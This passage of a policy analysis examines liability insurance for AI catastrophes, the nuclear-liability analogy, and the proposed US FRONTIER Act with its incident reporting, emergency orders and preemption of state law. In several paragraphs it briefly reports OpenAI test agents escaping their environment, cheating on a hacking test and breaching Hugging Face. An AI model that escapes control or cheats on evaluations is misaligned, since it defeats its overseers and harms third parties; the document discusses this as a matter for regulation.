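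Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell coverage of up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual price of 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit. At 8 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $160 million a year. A nuclear plant pays about a fortieth of that rate. Trout expects nobody would sell a policy above roughly $500 million without government pressure. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool if the developers did not.

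He says that halting AI development because nobody will insure it would be a "pyrrhic victory". People who consider frontier models too dangerous to build might disagree, since a refusal by every insurer would be evidence for their view. But insurers also refuse risks they do not understand, so the refusal would be weak evidence of how large the danger was.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two academics who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout concedes much of this but replies that even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's operations would make the developer consider some of the cost of expanding. Insurers could also require specific safeguards, as cyber insurers already require customers to use more than a password to log in. He presents insurance as an addition to public regulation, and the nuclear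 scheme has always worked alongside licences and inspections.

### Where reactors and AI models differ

The analogy is strongest on the number of companies. There are few frontier developers, as there are few reactor owners, so an insurer can inspect each of them and a legislature can name who must pay. But having fewer companies also makes each one's share larger. Ten developers would each have to pay $1.5 billion to raise what 95 reactors raise at $158 million each. Reactors are also better security for a debt. If an owner fails to pay its share, the NRC can guarantee the payment and recover the money from the plant and its revenue. An AI start-up offers less to recover because its main assets are its software and its staff, who can leave.

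AI losses may also be more correlated than nuclear losses. A reactor accident mostly harms the surrounding region, but a popular model runs in many countries at once. If attackers found a flaw in it, thousands of businesses might make claims in the same week. Rival models might share the flaw, because developers use similar data and methods. If three of the ten developers in the example had separate $30 billion accidents, every developer could owe $4.5 billion, probably when investors had become reluctant to lend to any of them. A US scheme would also have to decide whether foreign victims could claim from the same $17 billion.

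Tracing the cause of harm is difficult in both industries. After a nuclear accident, investigators can usually tell which plant released the radiation, but they may be unable to tell whether the radiation caused a particular person's cancer. After an attack using AI, they may not know which model the attacker used, especially if he ran published weights on his own computer. An insurer cannot pay until somebody identifies its customer as the source of the harm.

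Exclusive liability suits a reactor because its owner controls it, but it works less well for a model with published weights. If only the original developer could be liable, anyone who removed the model's safeguards would have less reason to be careful. Nuclear operators do remain liable when they fail to protect a plant against outsiders. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI companies should also be responsible for downstream harm, even when others misuse their systems. The comparison with nuclear operators is convincing for stolen weights, but legislators would also need a rule for people who modify published models.

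Nobody has useful statistics on catastrophic AI losses. Nuclear insurers also began with almost no accidents to study, but they could estimate how pumps and valves would fail. A nuclear plant also stays much the same for decades, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times in a year. Engineers cannot yet predict from a model's weights what it will do, so an insurer would have to rely heavily on tests and on incidents the developer reported.

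The argument for a cap is also weaker for AI. Congress limited nuclear liability to get an industry started, whereas frontier developers have raised enormous sums without any limit on their liability. A cap could still be worthwhile if victims were guaranteed payment in exchange. In the example, the cap leaves $13 billion of the loss to victims or the state. If the accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected cost of that share is $13 million a year. The state could charge the developer that amount as a premium, which would remove the developer's subsidy if officials had estimated the risk correctly. Trout suggests such premiums for disasters that private insurers cannot cover.

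### Safety records as a condition of the cap

Kierans and colleagues, one of whom works at Hugging Face, take a different lesson from the nuclear industry. They cite research on Japan before Fukushima, where operators followed formal procedures but overlooked awkward facts about safety. They want the NIST framework, the US government's voluntary guidelines on AI risk, to have developers record how they deal with safety problems and why they accept particular risks. They also want it to warn against ignoring unwelcome findings, limit automated decisions about risk, have organisations show what they learned from their mistakes, and bring in people with different kinds of expertise.

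These records would show more than the frameworks that California requires developers to publish. In OpenAI's case, they might have shown why staff let the hacking test continue after an alarm. Victims could use the records to prove negligence, and a careful developer could use them to defend itself. Under Trout's scheme, an insurer would want to see them before setting a premium.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify developers' practices, and that a cap on liability could encourage developers to take part. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself. If certified developers received the cap without having to guarantee any money, victims would be in much the same position as under the Illinois bill.

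### Insurance for ordinary AI accidents

By late 2025, most AI developers and business users relied on insurance policies written for other risks. Trout describes three that developers may hold. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers customers' losses from a faulty service, and general liability insurance covers injuries and property damage. Some cyber policies might pay if an AI agent created a security flaw. Insurance brokers generally expected these policies, together with the customers' own, to cover most of the kinds of AI accidents seen so far, such as those caused by invented answers.

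Few of the policies mentioned AI. Courts usually interpret unclear wording in favour of the customer, which gives insurers a reason to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. Other insurers saw a market for AI cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for losses from poorly performing AI systems, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London.

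AI catastrophes were largely uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any single claim. Little is publicly known about individual developers' insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. A payout of $300 million would cover 1 percent of a $30 billion loss.

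The new exclusions could matter more to people hurt by everyday uses of AI. Suppose a home-care company with $300,000 in assets uses an AI assistant to plan clients' medication, and an error puts a woman in hospital at a cost of $1 million. If the company's insurance covers the accident, she can recover the whole amount. If the policy excludes AI, she can collect at most $300,000 from the company and must sue the software's developer for the rest. The company may not notice the exclusion until she makes a claim.

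Ordinary US insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents too, but the Price-Anderson Act provides other cover for victims. No law does the same for victims of AI accidents whose insurers have excluded AI. Trout's preferred law would not help the woman in hospital, because it covers only catastrophes. The broader law that he rejects might help her, provided it did not let insurers exclude that kind of accident. He objects mainly that it would do little to prevent harm, but that matters less if the aim is to compensate people, which is why most US states require drivers to carry insurance. A compulsory $100 million policy would also have paid for five awards of $20 million against Character.AI without the company using any of its own assets.

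## The FRONTIER Act and the division between federal and state law

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later drafted the CLAIM Act, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It would write the division between development and use into US law. Federal officials would oversee catastrophic risks from frontier models, and federal law would displace state law, which is called preemption, so states could no longer make developers disclose those risks, undergo audits or report incidents. States could still regulate deployers and apply general technology law to everyone.

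OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, which is also California's threshold. A company's duties grow with its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years. Larger developers also have all the duties of smaller ones.

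| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

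*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies. It praises the bill for closing a gap in an earlier draft, which exempted developers with plenty of capital but no revenue. But a company like Safe Superintelligence could still spend billions without needing a framework or an auditor, as long as its revenue stayed at or below $50 million. Until it released a model to outsiders, it would only have to report incidents.

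The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the act would gradually stop covering dangerous capabilities as they took less computing power to reach.

### What the verifier would check

Under SB 53, a developer can comply by making weak promises and keeping them. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies even though its framework describes its practices only in cursory terms. H.R. 9925 would create an Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Bullock's main argument is that the Commerce Department has decades of experience with complex technical rules, which no state agency can match. He was writing about the June draft of the bill, but the argument also fits the July version. However, the July version provides no money for the new office.

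For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, including those for models it used only internally. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a weaker standard than negligence. Take the hypothetical developer whose model carries $1 billion in expected harm, half of which a $200 million precaution would prevent. If the model's expected benefits are worth $5 billion, it passes the test without the precaution. A court applying negligence would ask whether the precaution was worth its cost, and here the harm prevented exceeds the cost by $300 million.

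The developer could also reject the verifier's advice. It would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill sets no penalty for leaving a problem unsolved, although later regulations might require corrections. Bullock had criticised the June draft for the same weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, objects that the company that profits from a dangerous model would still decide whether to release it.

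Breaking the rules on disclosure, audits or reporting could cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A large developer that went without a required audit for a year could owe up to $365 million. That is more than the $200 million cost of the precaution, but the penalty is for the missing audit and would not make the developer take the precaution.

### Incident reports and emergency orders

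A frontier developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define loss of control. If the term covered OpenAI's escaped agents, the company would have had to report the July 5 break-in by July 8, the same deadline SB 1047 would have set. A report could have been due as early as late May, when OpenAI staff first noticed agents escaping.

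A report alone would not have stopped the tests. The Under Secretary could have ordered OpenAI, which would almost certainly be in the top tier, to get an extra assessment, but the tests could have continued in the meantime. Only the Secretary of Commerce could have halted them, by issuing an emergency order. Such an order can suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with casualties or damage on the same scale as in SB 53. That would have been hard to show for agents trying to cheat on a hacking test.

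The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, and in an emergency could do so without warning the developer. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. Until there was a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the suspension.

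Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, or $450 million over the full length of a provisional order. Anyone who willfully disobeyed could also go to prison for up to ten years. Because managers would face prison themselves, the threat can deter them even when the company could never pay for the harm.

Under Anthropic's own draft bill, only a court could order a suspension. This would give developers more protection against political decisions, in which Anthropic has an obvious interest because a federal order took two of its models offline in June. Requiring a judge's approval need not cause much delay, since American courts can issue temporary orders within a day or so if the government has evidence. Getting that evidence may be harder, because, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, H.R. 9925 gives officials no power to subpoena documents. Verifiers can inspect a company's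 records in the top tier, but outside it the Secretary would depend heavily on what developers chose to report.

### Which state laws would survive

Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. The likely results for different kinds of state law are:

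| State law | Would it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's duty to publish a safety framework | No | It requires disclosure of catastrophic risks |
| Illinois's yearly audit | No | It requires an outside audit |
| California's protection for safety staff who speak out | Probably | It concerns disclosures by employees, not by the developer |
| Colorado's notices to job applicants | Yes | They are a duty on deployers |
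| Age checks for chatbots | Yes | The bill exempts laws that protect minors |
| A statute making frontier developers strictly liable | Probably | It requires no disclosure, audit or report |
| A duty on makers of medical AI to report dangerous errors | Perhaps not | The clause on incidents is not limited to catastrophes |

The last row shows that the bill would take away more state power than it replaces with federal rules. Its incident-reporting clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever their scale, and its definition of an AI developer includes anyone who builds or owns a model, unless the company is solely a deployer. A small firm that makes diagnostic software would not have to report incidents under federal law, because its model was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, yet a state might be unable to require reports either. Americans for Responsible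 Innovation warns that courts could apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. Limiting the clause to catastrophic risks, as the other two areas already are, would solve most of this problem.

The word "new" could also cause a dispute. California might argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they predate the federal act. The sponsors' summary contradicts that reading, but judges give more weight to a statute's text.

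The timing also favours developers. The state laws would lose their force at once, while large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, for example, no US law would require those companies to have a framework until March 1, 2028. The licensed verifiers would start later still. If a court struck down the federal disclosure duties for violating free speech, the ban on state laws could remain in force, and developers might have no disclosure duties at either level.

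### Whether victims could still sue

H.R. 9925 doesn't mention tort law, but it bars states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" in the three areas. American courts have sometimes treated a jury's verdict as a requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on different state requirements for medical devices blocked a patient's negligence and strict liability claims over an approved catheter. A Senate Commerce Committee document on another preemption proposal used similar reasoning to warn that victims could lose wrongful-death claims.

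The FRONTIER Act is safer for victims because it preserves "generally applicable" laws that do not target AI developers, including negligence and product liability law. The families in the Chicago nerve-agent example could therefore still sue the developer for careless testing. The developer could most plausibly use the act to fight a claim that it should have warned the public, since that claim comes close to asserting a duty to disclose catastrophic risks.

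Just Security notes that courts may interpret "generally applicable" in ways legislators did not expect. A clause preserving state law also doesn't always protect a claim that conflicts with federal policy. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the federal car-safety act preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court still rejected a claim over a missing airbag because regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. An AI developer could make a similar argument if Commerce Department rules deliberately let developers choose among safeguards. A sentence expressly preserving tort claims against developers would greatly reduce this risk.

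The bill gives victims no new claim against developers. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the federal reports could seek penalties, but the money would not go to victims. The bill would not have strengthened Hugging Face's claim for its staff time. It might still help victims prove negligence, because developers would have to publish redacted audits and assessments, and courts could order them to produce the full versions. Trahan's CLAIM Act and the federal product-liability bills deal with compensation separately.

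Victims would lose one possible defendant, the licensed verifier that had assessed the model. Verifiers would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving that model unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Even then, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the federal rules could not be liable. If a verifier carelessly approved the model used in Chicago, the 150 families could not sue the verifier. A business whose property was destroyed could not sue the verifier even for willful misconduct.

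Without some protection from lawsuits, few firms might be willing to work as verifiers, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But Bullock argues that auditors paid by the companies they inspect tend to compete by being lenient, and that under the Illinois law only the uncertain threat of lawsuits discourages this. H.R. 9925 removes most of that threat for verifiers and relies instead on the Under Secretary's power to revoke their licences. Nuclear law also shields suppliers from claims, but it guarantees money for victims in exchange.

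Senators have discussed a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable precautions regardless of what their frameworks promised. The duty would apply to the hypothetical developer that skips a worthwhile precaution. Its effect on victims would depend on who could enforce it and whether it replaced state negligence law. Victims would be worse off than under H.R. 9925 if only officials could enforce the federal duty and the law broadly preempted state law. Neither the Senate talks nor a separate framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, had led to a law by early December 2026.

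### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model. It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, such as training, fine-tuning and testing. Bullock considered the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall, because courts would probably apply the preemption to more than the three state frontier laws.

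Other critics were harsher. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter predicting that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

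The July bill limited preemption to three areas but made it permanent. It also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added the emergency orders, but dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. The narrower preemption is close to what Bullock had called "a very reasonable compromise", in which federal audits, disclosures and incident reports replace the state versions.

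On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning the federal act would override state laws that protect people less than it does but leave more protective ones in place. The full text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

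A floor would be hard to apply to a law that is stricter in some ways and looser in others. SB 53 covers fewer incidents than H.R. 9925 and gives developers 15 days to report most of them, but it protects whistleblowers and H.R. 9925 does not. If courts compared the laws provision by provision, California would keep its whistleblower rules and lose its reporting rules. If they compared whole statutes, they would have to decide which law protected people more, with no obvious way to weigh one provision against another.

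### What industry, privacy advocates and states want

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, wants one national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a panel on December 1 that different state rules impose the heaviest costs on smaller businesses. He gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Using the association's own assumptions, CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that would come from extra tax revenue if companies adopt AI faster.

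H.R. 9925 would do little about Schruers's example, because it leaves states free to pass laws protecting minors. It also wouldn't help small businesses much, since the state laws it targets apply mainly to a few very large developers. The costs he describes come mostly from rules on how AI is used, which the bill leaves to the states.

EPIC, the privacy group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Its director, Alan Butler, told the panel that courts could then resolve direct conflicts between federal and state law in the ordinary way, without broad preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. His division is close to the one in H.R. 9925.

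Fiefia has nevertheless written his own frontier bill because Congress has not acted. His HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House told Utah's Senate leader in February that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Section 9(b) would block most of HB 286's duties on catastrophic risk, but Utah could still pass its protections for children who use chatbots.

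### What Washington has done without a frontier law

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement declaring that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

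Butler replies that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. He is right about the order itself, because preemption must be based on the Constitution, a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The Justice Department can sue a state, but it has to persuade a judge that one of these overrides the state's law. Unless Congress passes a frontier statute, there is little federal law for SB 53 to conflict with.

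The administration at first relied on cooperation to oversee frontier models. An executive order set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test the models' hacking abilities before release. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely. He takes no firm view on whether the danger justified the decision, but criticises the government for improvising with powers designed for other purposes and denying the company due process.

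H.R. 9925 would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other restriction imposed for that reason. But the government might still use export controls for another reason, such as keeping a technology away from a rival country.

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that dismissed its auditor would risk only its reputation and its relations with the White House. Neither the accord nor the June order gave people harmed by a model a claim for compensation.

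### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and a September copy of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no further action. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so supporters will have to reintroduce it. The incoming majority makes Trahan's floor more likely to replace the original preemption clause in the House, and she may go ahead without Obernolte.

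A Democratic bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. At the December 1 panel, Butler did not expect Trump to sign a bill within a year, and Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive law in that time. Schruers expected some federal progress but questioned how much.

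States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Fiefia defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary and went on to win a seat in the state Senate. He plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in 2027.
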